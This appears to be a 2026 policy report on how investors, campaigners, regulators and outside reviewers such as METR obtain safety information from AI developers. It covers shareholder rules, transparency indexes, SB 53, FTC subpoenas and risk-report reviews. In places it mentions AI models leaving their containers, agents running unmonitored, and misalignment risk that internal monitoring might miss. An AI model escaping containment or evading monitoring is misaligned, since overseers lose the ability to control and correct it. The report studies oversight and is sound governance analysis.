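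Under the current rule, someone who bought shares on 19 November 2026 and keeps at least $25,000 worth can file a proposal from 19 November 2027. At the offer price, $25,000 was about 300 shares. A holder of $15,000 worth has to wait until November 2028, and a holder of $2,000 worth until November 2029. These dates assume that the SEC has not abolished the rule by then.

Even the first group might miss the 2028 meeting. Companies normally set the deadline for proposals 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement. If Anthropic sends its first statement as a listed company in April 2027, the deadline for the 2028 meeting will fall in December, a few weeks after these buyers qualify. If it sends the statement before mid-March, they will probably have to wait for the 2029 meeting.

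Earlier investors and employees may be able to file much sooner. The rule counts how long a person has held shares that can vote on the proposal, and its text does not require the shares to have been listed during that time. So someone who has owned voting stock since 2023 has a good argument that they can file a proposal for a 2027 meeting with only $2,000 of shares. Amazon and Google cannot do this with their Class N shares, which carry no vote on such proposals.

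Anthropic could object that unlisted shares had no market price to prove their value, or that the required holding period restarted when an investor's preferred stock converted to Class A. SEC staff no longer resolve such disputes, so the company could leave the proposal out and see whether the filer sued. An employee would also have to consider what it would mean to petition their employer in public. But some of Anthropic's senior researchers have already said publicly that the technology could cause human extinction, so a proposal from an employee is not far-fetched.

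In the meantime, filers can submit proposals to Anthropic's listed investors. After the offering, Amazon owned about 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%. Filers could ask either of them what safety information it receives as an investor and how it uses that information. Amazon would probably reply that Anthropic is a separate organisation, as Microsoft did about OpenAI. It could less easily give that answer if asked what it checks itself before it invests. SOC has filed proposals for 2027 at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, but these concern financial returns on AI spending, not safety.

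### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, owns the AI developer xAI. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports that SpaceX published its prospectus on 20 May 2026 and aimed to list on 12 June. SpaceX now trades on Nasdaq, and Benzinga reports that a dual-class structure gives Musk significant voting power. If SpaceX listed on schedule, its first public buyers could meet the one-year federal holding period in June 2027, five months before Anthropic's first public buyers could.

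Shareholders who want to file resolutions at SpaceX may face a bigger obstacle than timing. The company moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024, so it may be able to adopt that state's much stricter conditions for filers. If it does and the federal rule is removed, hardly any safety group could afford to file.

SOC tried a different approach at SpaceX, writing to the SEC on 16 June with questions about the company's disclosures after warning investors on 4 June. The SEC can make a company correct a prospectus before the sale, which no investor can do alone, but the letter came four days after the planned listing date and was probably too late.

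In September 2026, OpenAI was still in the earlier stages of preparing to list, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Until it lists, public investors can put questions about it to a vote only at companies that own part of it, such as Microsoft. A non-profit foundation has appointed OpenAI's board since the company restructured in 2025. If the foundation keeps that right after a listing, OpenAI's public shareholders will have no more power to replace directors than Anthropic's shareholders have.

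## Questionnaires and scorecards for AI developers

Campaigners can send an AI company a list of questions and publish the replies without owning shares in it, even if it is private, like Anthropic or OpenAI. Two organisations regularly do something similar. Researchers at Stanford University score how much AI companies disclose about their models, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has experts grade companies' safety work. Governments and campaigners have also sent their own lists, usually only once.

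### Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Stanford index began in October 2023 and covers companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other AI products run on. It has 100 indicators, each a yes-or-no question worth one point. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) divides the current indicators into three groups: 34 on what went into the model, such as data and computing power; 30 on the model itself, including its risks and safeguards; and 36 on how people use it and how the company monitors that use. Each indicator comes with an example of a good answer and notes on what counts as an answer.

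Two researchers separately score every company on every indicator. In 2025 they agreed on 89% of 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. They then send each company its draft score, and the company can correct or add to its answers. That stage raised the average score by nearly ten points.

In 2023 the researchers looked for the answers in public documents, much as Ranking Digital Rights does. From 2024 they asked each company to write a report answering all 100 questions, and then published the reports. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators in 2024, and three of the smaller developers earned about half of their points from it.

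In 2024 the researchers approached 19 developers and 14 wrote a report, but in 2025 only seven of 23 did. The researchers compiled reports themselves for six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and they got no score. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

| Edition | Companies scored | Who wrote the reports | Mean | Highest | Lowest |
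|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers | 37 | 54 (Meta) | 12 (Amazon) |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies | 58 | 85 (BigCode) | 33 (Adept) |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies, researchers for the other six | 41 | 95 (IBM) | 14 (Midjourney, xAI) |

### What the fall from 58 to 41 means

Wan and colleagues present the lower average in 2025 as a decline in transparency. Much of the fall has other causes.

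The researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged. They wrote 55 new ones, adapted the other 36 from old ones, and made several of them harder. Previously, a developer could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation". Now it must list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, says the aim was to make disclosures useful. That is a good reason to change the questions, but a lower score need not mean that a company became more secretive. The same was true when Ranking Digital Rights added harder questions in 2020.

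The list of companies also changed. Five of the 14 developers from 2024, which had averaged about 63 points, were missing in 2025. The four new companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged about 22. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell from 55 to 49, so the change in companies accounts for roughly two thirds of the 17-point fall.

Two of those nine, Anthropic and Mistral, wrote their own reports in 2024 but left the job to the researchers in 2025. This probably lowered their scores, since the reports the researchers compiled scored about half as high as those companies wrote themselves. The other seven averaged 56 in 2024 and 54 in 2025, when the questions were harder.

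But some companies' scores changed much more than the average. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, gained 16. The other five lost points, including 29 at Meta and 14 at OpenAI. Harder questions may explain some of these losses, but not all of them. OpenAI named Microsoft as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. Meta had published a technical report for Llama 2 but released none for Llama 4. A company's old and new answers to the same question are much better evidence that it is disclosing less than the average is, and they are easy to compare because the index keeps both.

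### What the index finds out about safety

Most of the indicators cover subjects such as training data, energy use and terms of service. On those closest to safety, companies are much more willing to describe a process than to publish its results.

| What the company disclosed, 2025 | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| The risks it considered when developing the model | 9 |
| How it protects the model from theft | 8 |
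| The level of risk it would find unacceptable | 7 |
| Which outside parties it hired to assess risks | 5 |
| Results of its own risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Evidence that its safeguards work | 3 |
| Enough detail for outsiders to repeat its risk tests | 1 |

Disclosure about how companies protect their models from theft has improved, which is encouraging. An earlier study of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration they would protect their models found that 11 had published nothing about how. Wan and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to new disclosures that companies made for the index. Anthropic and Google both answered the question about theft, even though companies often argue that discussing security helps attackers. Both gave security as a reason for withholding other information.

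The index is also useful when companies refuse to answer. Anthropic responded to 27 indicators with the same sentence, saying the information was proprietary. Google declined to answer 30, but sometimes gave a reason specific to the question. For example, it argued that disclosing the exact amount of computing used for training could help competitors work out its methods. Outsiders can dispute a specific reason like that and ask why another company published the same figure without apparent harm.

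A high score is not evidence that a company's models are safe, or even that the company had anything difficult to disclose. IBM got 95 points, more than twice as many as Anthropic. It told the researchers that one of its models had cost about $10 million to build, which is small for this industry. Its business customers also want to know what they are buying. A company can also get a point by saying that it lacks the information and naming whoever has it. On data about how people use their models, IBM scored 80% and Writer 100%, although both said that their customers did not give them key parts of it.

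The index scores one released flagship model per company, so it does not cover models that developers use only internally.

Producing the 2025 edition took a year, which would put off most campaign groups. The researchers also used an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to search for information about the six companies that had not written reports. On average, for each company, the agent found material the researchers had missed on 13 indicators and missed material they had found on eight. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so experts still had to check everything. Agents have improved a great deal since then, and a small organisation could probably now produce a first draft of such a scorecard fairly cheaply.

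### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses safety practices more than transparency and relies on judgement instead of yes-or-no questions. The fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What they include | Best grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Dangerous-capability tests, outside testing | C+ (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind) |
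| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, serious incidents, military use | B- (Anthropic) |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Risk thresholds, who has authority | B- (Anthropic) |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling advanced AI, internal monitoring | D+ (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection for whistleblowers | B (Anthropic) |
| Information sharing | 10 | Incident reporting, positions on regulation | B+ (Anthropic) |

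The institute collects public documents, news reports and test results for each company, and sends the companies a survey to fill the gaps. Seven outside experts, most of them professors, then read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in each domain they know about. They decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. The institute averages their grades for each domain, then averages the domain grades. It publishes the evidence and some of the experts' comments but keeps each expert's grades confidential.

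The table below sets the July 2026 results beside those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), from December.

| Company | Answered the 2026 survey | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Yes | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | Yes | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
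| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | No | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | No | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | No | – | F (0.33) |

Small changes in these grades mean very little. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03, and the report still lists it as a C+ in one place. The institute also added an expert and two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, between the two editions. The falls at xAI and DeepSeek are large enough to take more seriously.

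All five companies that answered the survey finished above the four that did not, probably because companies with more safety work to describe are now more willing to answer. Answering is itself one of the ten indicators on information sharing, but it did not determine the grades in July 2025, when Anthropic came first without answering and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) answered and failed.

The institute has strong views, and some of them affect the grades. Another information-sharing indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could reasonably object to losing marks for not joining the institute's campaign, although one indicator out of 37 cannot change the overall grade much.

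### What companies told the survey

The Future of Life Institute emailed its 34 questions in April 2026 and published the answers in full. Five of nine companies replied, compared with three of seven a year earlier. Its *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) lists OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI as having answered the earlier survey, and Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind and Meta as not having answered. Companies may skip questions, and in 2026 Google DeepMind and Z.ai both skipped the section on whistleblowing by answering that nothing had changed since the previous year.

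The best answers contain facts that a company had little reason to volunteer. OpenAI said that outside experts had finished their safety tests only after the model was in broad use inside the company. Those tests therefore could not have protected OpenAI from the risks of that internal use. The expert panel criticised this, and the institute now recommends that OpenAI assess such risks before broad internal use.

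OpenAI also told the institute which of its outside testers had no financial ties to OpenAI. It listed only the British and American government institutes that test AI models and METR, a non-profit research group. It left out three other testers it had named, Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio. Google DeepMind said that it pays its testers, but never on condition that they reach a particular conclusion. Both companies have the final say over what their own model documents report about the results.

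One question was whether the company has a written policy of telling the authorities when a model proves too dangerous to release under its own rules. OpenAI answered that it had none. That reflects badly on OpenAI, but it is a very useful survey answer because anyone can check next year whether it has changed. Google DeepMind's answer sounds better but commits the company to very little. It quoted its safety framework, which says that in such a case "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" where this would make AI safer.

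Another question was whether the company had released the same version of its model that it had tested. The options were yes; no, but the company had described all the changes in its documents; and no, without describing them. Google chose the second, but explained in the comments that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing and had not mentioned them in the model card. It justified its choice by pointing to a fuller report on an earlier model, Gemini 3.0 Pro. The changes may well have been trivial, but without the comments nobody would have known that the option Google chose was wrong for this model.

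Companies gave much less useful answers to the survey's question about roughly how many technical staff worked in each safety team. OpenAI named its teams and two of their leaders, Anthropic linked to its teams' web pages, and Meta listed team names. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". The companies all know these figures, and publishing them seems unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

Z.ai's answers also show why outsiders need a way to check. It ticked every box in a question about emergencies. It said it had tested its ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, had held a live drill in the past year and had an incident team on call day and night. It has published no safety framework, and when asked about its plan for keeping very advanced AI under control, it said it had one internally but the field was changing too fast to publish it. All of this may be true, but the institute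 concedes that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

The questionnaire also went out of date quickly. It listed GPT-5 as OpenAI's most capable public model and Gemini 2.5 Pro as Google's, so the two companies answered about GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro instead. A survey published once or twice a year will always describe models that developers have replaced or are about to replace. Questions about policies, such as whom a company must notify, stay useful for longer.

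### Questions from governments

In the weeks before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies in nine areas. These included how a company would decide whether a more capable model was safe to build, how it tested for dangerous abilities, how it protected its models from theft and how outsiders could report flaws. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all published answers, apparently every company the government had asked. No developer wanted to be the one that refused just before a summit with heads of government.

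The quality of the answers varied. On scaling up, Anthropic could point to a policy, adopted that September, to repeat its dangerous-capability tests each time the effective computing power used in training had grown fourfold. An outsider can understand that rule and ask whether the company kept it. OpenAI deferred its answer, writing that it was developing a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". It published a safety framework that December.

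At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised to publish safety frameworks. More than two years later, neither Mistral nor Zhipu had published one, according to the Future of Life Institute, which gave Mistral an F and Zhipu a D- on safety frameworks. The good response before Bletchley therefore depended heavily on timing, and once the summits were over, governments did little to punish companies that broke their promises.

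On 22 July 2024, Brian Schatz and four other US senators sent OpenAI twelve questions after employees accused the company of rushing its safety tests and silencing critics. The senators asked whether it would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research, stop enforcing agreements that barred former staff from criticising it, and let the government test its next major model before release. OpenAI replied within two weeks.

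In its reply to the senators, OpenAI was specific about its non-disparagement agreements. It said it would not enforce them, and it had already started to cancel them after an outcry in May 2024. It was evasive about computing power. It said its 20% promise covered safety work across the whole company over several years, but did not say how much computing power safety researchers had received so far. The senators made it easy to avoid giving a figure by asking a yes-or-no question about the future. If they had asked for the share in the previous quarter, OpenAI would have found it harder to answer by restating its promise.

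A letter to one company also gives readers nothing to compare the answer with. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has tried to solve this with a common reporting form. Companies use it to report how they follow the code of conduct for advanced AI that the G7 countries agreed in 2023 through the Hiroshima process. Any developer has been able to fill it in since February 2025, and the OECD publishes the answers without grading them.

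Twenty organisations answered in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta or xAI. The invitation was open to everyone, so there is no meaningful response rate. The form has seven sections on how a company identifies risks, manages them, secures its systems, reports on its models, handles incidents, labels AI-generated content and supports safety research and wider social goals. Most questions are about how the organisation does something, so a company can answer honestly and at length without reporting any test results. Readers then have to compare several pages of prose from each company. Giving companies an example of a good answer, as the Stanford researchers do, would help.

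Answering the OECD form does count in the institute's index, as one of the ten indicators on information sharing.

### Open letters with numbered questions

Campaigners can copy the senators' method at almost no cost. In August 2025 the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies, organised an open letter to OpenAI about its plan to restructure. More than 100 people signed it, including Nobel laureates and former OpenAI employees. It put seven questions to the company:

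1. Would it still have a legal duty to put its charitable mission before profit?
2. Would its non-profit keep full control?
3. Which of the non-profit's directors would receive shares?
4. Would it keep its limits on investors' profits?
5. Did it plan to sell artificial general intelligence commercially once it had developed it?
6. Would it stand by its charter, including a pledge to stop competing with a responsible rival that was close to building such a system?
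7. Would it publish its operating agreement and an estimate of the profits above those limits?

Most of the questions needed only a yes or a no, and none asked for information that would be dangerous to publish. OpenAI did not publish answers to them one by one. Some of the answers became clear in October, when it completed the restructuring after negotiating with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The non-profit kept the right to appoint the company's board, and the restructuring removed the profit limits. The two attorneys general could have sued to block the plan, so OpenAI had to give them answers that it could withhold from the letter's signatories.

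While fighting a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several of its critics, including the Midas Project, one of the organisers, for information about their funding and their communications about the restructuring. Whatever their legal merits, such subpoenas could deter small groups that cannot afford lawyers, as could Exxon's suit against Arjuna Capital.

The same month, the campaign group PauseAI organised a letter to Google DeepMind, signed by 60 British parliamentarians. Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published its first safety document on the model several weeks later. The parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the promise it had made in Seoul. They asked it to define when a model counts as deployed, to say when it would publish safety reports, and to name the government agencies and outside groups that test each model. Google replied that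 it was keeping its commitments. It later named three outside testers for Gemini 3.1 Pro in its answers to the institute's survey. There is no sign that the letter caused this, but the disclosure suggests that a company may answer questions in a routine survey that it will not answer when accused of breaking a promise.

### Whether scorecards reward paperwork

Critics attacked the first Stanford index within days of its publication. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) objected that it defined transparency in a way that suited technology companies. Some of them belonged to EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models, and the critique also appeared on its blog. They argued that the index really measured how well a company had documented a commercial product. A volunteer project could publish its model, code and data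 and still lose points for lacking the policies and user statistics that a large company routinely produces.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) partly anticipated this criticism. It acknowledged that indexes have limitations, explained how the team chose and weighted the indicators, and promised to adjust them in later editions. The 2025 edition did so. A company that says outsiders can repeat its tests must now publish the code and prompts, so a well-written description is not enough. Wan and colleagues also restricted the index to commercial developers, on the grounds that others work differently, which addresses the complaint about volunteers by excluding them.

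The same objection applies more strongly to the AI Safety Index, because it is presented as an assessment of safety. Its website lists ways for companies to improve their scores "with relatively modest effort", and for four of the nine companies the list starts with publishing a safety framework and a governance structure. The Future of Life Institute states in its two-page summary that the index aims to create reputational pressure to meet higher standards. A company that can relieve that pressure by publishing a modest document may never meet those standards. But the institute also recommends much more demanding changes, such as removing the power of OpenAI's leaders to overrule the company's safety advisers.

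Anthropic's grade for its safety framework gives some support to the critics, because readers who saw only the scorecard would have missed the company's retreat from a safety commitment. In early 2026 Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause development on its own if its models became too dangerous. One expert on the panel wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic's grade rose from C+ in December to B- in July. The panel liked the new framework's detail and its provision for outside reviews, and apparently gave these more weight than the retreat. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) gave the retreat more prominence than the grades, and reported similar ones by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

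The institute's main defence is that its experts can mark a company down for its conduct. Meta's whistleblowing policy did reasonably well on paper, but the experts lowered its grade because Meta had enforced an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising the company. Stanford's yes-or-no questions do not allow for this. But outsiders cannot reproduce the institute's grades, because each expert sets their own weights.

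Comparing grades for safety frameworks and current harms, the two domains that differ most in their evidence, gives a rough test of the objection. Framework grades depend on documents, while grades for current harms depend largely on benchmark results and reported incidents. If good paperwork went with good conduct, a company's two grades should be similar. The two grades are close for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But Meta got a C- for its framework and a D- for current harms, and xAI got a D and an F. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have published no framework, each got a D- in that domain and a C- for current harms. So for four of the nine companies, the framework grade was a poor guide to how their products behaved.

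This test uses only nine companies, and the same small panel awarded both sets of grades. It also does not assess the most dangerous capabilities, because benchmarks and news reports mostly cover products that the public can already use. A developer with a well-written framework, a well-behaved chatbot and an unsafe model used only inside the company would get good marks in both domains.

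## What legal duties and outside reviewers obtain

The Stanford index and the AI Safety Index depend on what developers publish or choose to say. Governments can order a developer to hand over information, and a few developers let outside reviewers read internal documents. Both methods produce material that shareholder votes and questionnaires have not, but much of it is not made public.

### What the laws require

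California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first state law written specifically for frontier AI, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

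These developers must also publish a report with each new model. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), it has to include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the part outsiders played. Only four of the 13 companies in the 2025 Stanford index had published the results of their own risk tests at release, so the law requires more than most companies disclosed voluntarily. But the developer writes the summaries and can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or the public, as long as it describes what kind of material it removed and why.

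Developers send two other kinds of information only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, they must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger. Large developers must also send summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. California exempts both from its public records law, so journalists can't get them through records requests.

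New York and the European Union also keep the more sensitive reports for officials.

| Rules | In force | Published | Seen only by officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Framework; report with each new model | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Safety framework | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Shortened framework and model reports, where publishing them would help to reduce risk | Full framework and model reports; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |

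New York has already opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect in January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require an independent audit of large developers every year, starting in 2028. An auditor could check whether a company followed its own framework, which readers cannot tell from the framework alone.

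The EU code is formally voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which binds any company that offers a powerful general-purpose model in Europe. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories must give the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each of their most powerful models, normally by the time they release it. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model. The AI Office can also demand documents and test the model, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The AI Office may therefore know much more about an American model than the developer's shareholders do.

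### California's first year

SB 53 produced few new frameworks, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had all published one before the law took effect. The legal duty had not made these frameworks good by July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's experts graded them between B- and D.

Anthropic wrote a separate document, its "frontier compliance framework", to comply with the law. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, complained that it was weaker than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and contained nothing binding about internal use. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. The law encourages this kind of caution because it penalises a developer for failing to follow its published framework, which makes every firm promise in that document a legal risk.

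In the best-known accusation under SB 53 so far, the Midas Project claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI broke the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model the company had rated as highly capable at hacking. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misalignment for such a model. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. Fortune reported that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

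Only the attorney general can seek penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and the maximum is $1 million per violation. That is trivial for companies of this size, though they would all want to avoid a public finding that they had broken a safety law.

The public does not yet know how many incidents developers have reported. California must start publishing annual summaries by 1 January 2027, but they will be anonymous. The numbers may be low because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The hacking incidents that Anthropic chose to disclose in July 2026 may well fall outside the definition.

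Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague agreement. It calls the law a foundational but limited regime. The analysis covers only the law's text, so it doesn't show how well companies have complied. Brookings, the Washington think tank, presents the law more sympathetically, as a way to gather evidence for later regulation. But if the most useful evidence stays with the Office of Emergency Services, researchers and legislators will have little to work with.

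SB 53 is stricter than the UK Modern Slavery Act about which subjects a company must cover, but a company can still follow a vague framework more easily than a precise one.

### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can choose its own questions for a single company. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Axios reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

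The FTC can subpoena a company's original emails, logs and drafts, which may differ from its public account. Investigators can question executives about them under oath, and a court can order the company to comply. Casar asked by letter how often Anthropic's models had left their containers but did not get a figure. The FTC could demand that figure and the logs behind it if both were relevant to its investigation.

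That condition matters because this investigation concerns unfair or deceptive business practices. A false claim to customers about safeguards clearly qualifies, but a dangerous model that a company has never sold or described to anyone fits that category less easily, even if it poses the greater risk.

The public may never see what the FTC finds, because federal law exempts material obtained in this way from freedom of information requests. The agency can give the material to congressional committees and use it in court. If it took action, it would normally publish a complaint or settlement. If it closes the investigation without a case, the documents will probably stay confidential.

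There are decent reasons to keep these investigations confidential. A company under investigation may have done nothing wrong, and it would fight much harder against handing over documents if its competitors could read them. But investors learn very little as a result. Anthropic has warned that the FTC investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. Shareholders cannot tell from that warning whether the agency has found a serious problem.

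### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic regularly publishes a risk report in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The August 2026 edition is 186 pages long. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also admitted that a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, had a gap that no one at the company noticed for eleven months.

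The public version included other embarrassing details. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources worked without monitoring or restrictions. He viewed Anthropic's report favourably, but on the presumption that the company had not silently left out the worst.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misalignment on eight claims. Some are about the models, such as the claim that they are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Others are about what would happen if a model misbehaved, and these depend partly on whether Anthropic's monitoring would catch it.

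In October, the research group METR reviewed this part of the report using only Anthropic's fuller internal version, and called its review "relatively lightweight" (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). For a review in March, METR (2026) had also received answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, but it removed nothing, and its comments did not change the conclusions.

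The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the safeguards or the training meant to align the models. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

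The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of all 186 public pages could not have known that they were getting too favourable a view of the monitoring.

The missing examples did not change METR's overall conclusion, so there is no sign that Anthropic was hiding an imminent catastrophe. But they affect how long readers can trust that conclusion. The risk may stay low with the next model if it is low because the safeguards work, but if it is low because current models cannot do much damage, a more capable model could raise it within months.

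Outsiders still can't see the examples, so they can't judge whether METR drew the right conclusion from them. This is also a single review of part of one report. But it is unusually direct evidence of how a long and fairly candid document can mislead, because the reviewers knew what Anthropic had left out. Somebody has to read the internal version to detect that kind of selective disclosure at an AI developer.

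METR had found a more basic fault in the previous risk report, which concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. In May, METR (2026) judged the report's evidence for this inadequate, but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR found the survey too small, and Anthropic's summary of it had counted a missing answer as a no.

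### Anthropic's answer and the redactions that remain

Anthropic had set out its general position in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the October review. The company says it cannot publish everything because some information would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. Its alternative is to give reviewers deep access and let them report their reasoned conclusions.

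Under the new arrangement, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with access much like that of its own staff. Anthropic can no longer veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can still require them to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

A company's right to redact can greatly limit what readers learn from an outside review. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March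 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times the earlier pace.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the public and private versions of the August report said about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speedup was considerable but less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public sentence reflected the central estimate fairly but conveyed the uncertainty poorly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning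 threshold in July.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who serves as its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That argument is reasonable for training methods but much less convincing for monitoring failures that the company has already fixed.

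Redactions have not always been so extensive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. METR also has the right to tell readers when its findings depend on information they cannot see, a notice that shareholders reading a system card do not get.

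Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that it makes sense to talk of auditing yet, because developers do not make standardised safety claims that somebody could prove or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A reviewer is therefore offering a judgement, which other experts can dispute only if they see the evidence. The auditors in Illinois will face the same problem. They may have little more to rely on than the framework that the developer wrote for itself, whereas financial auditors have detailed accounting rules.

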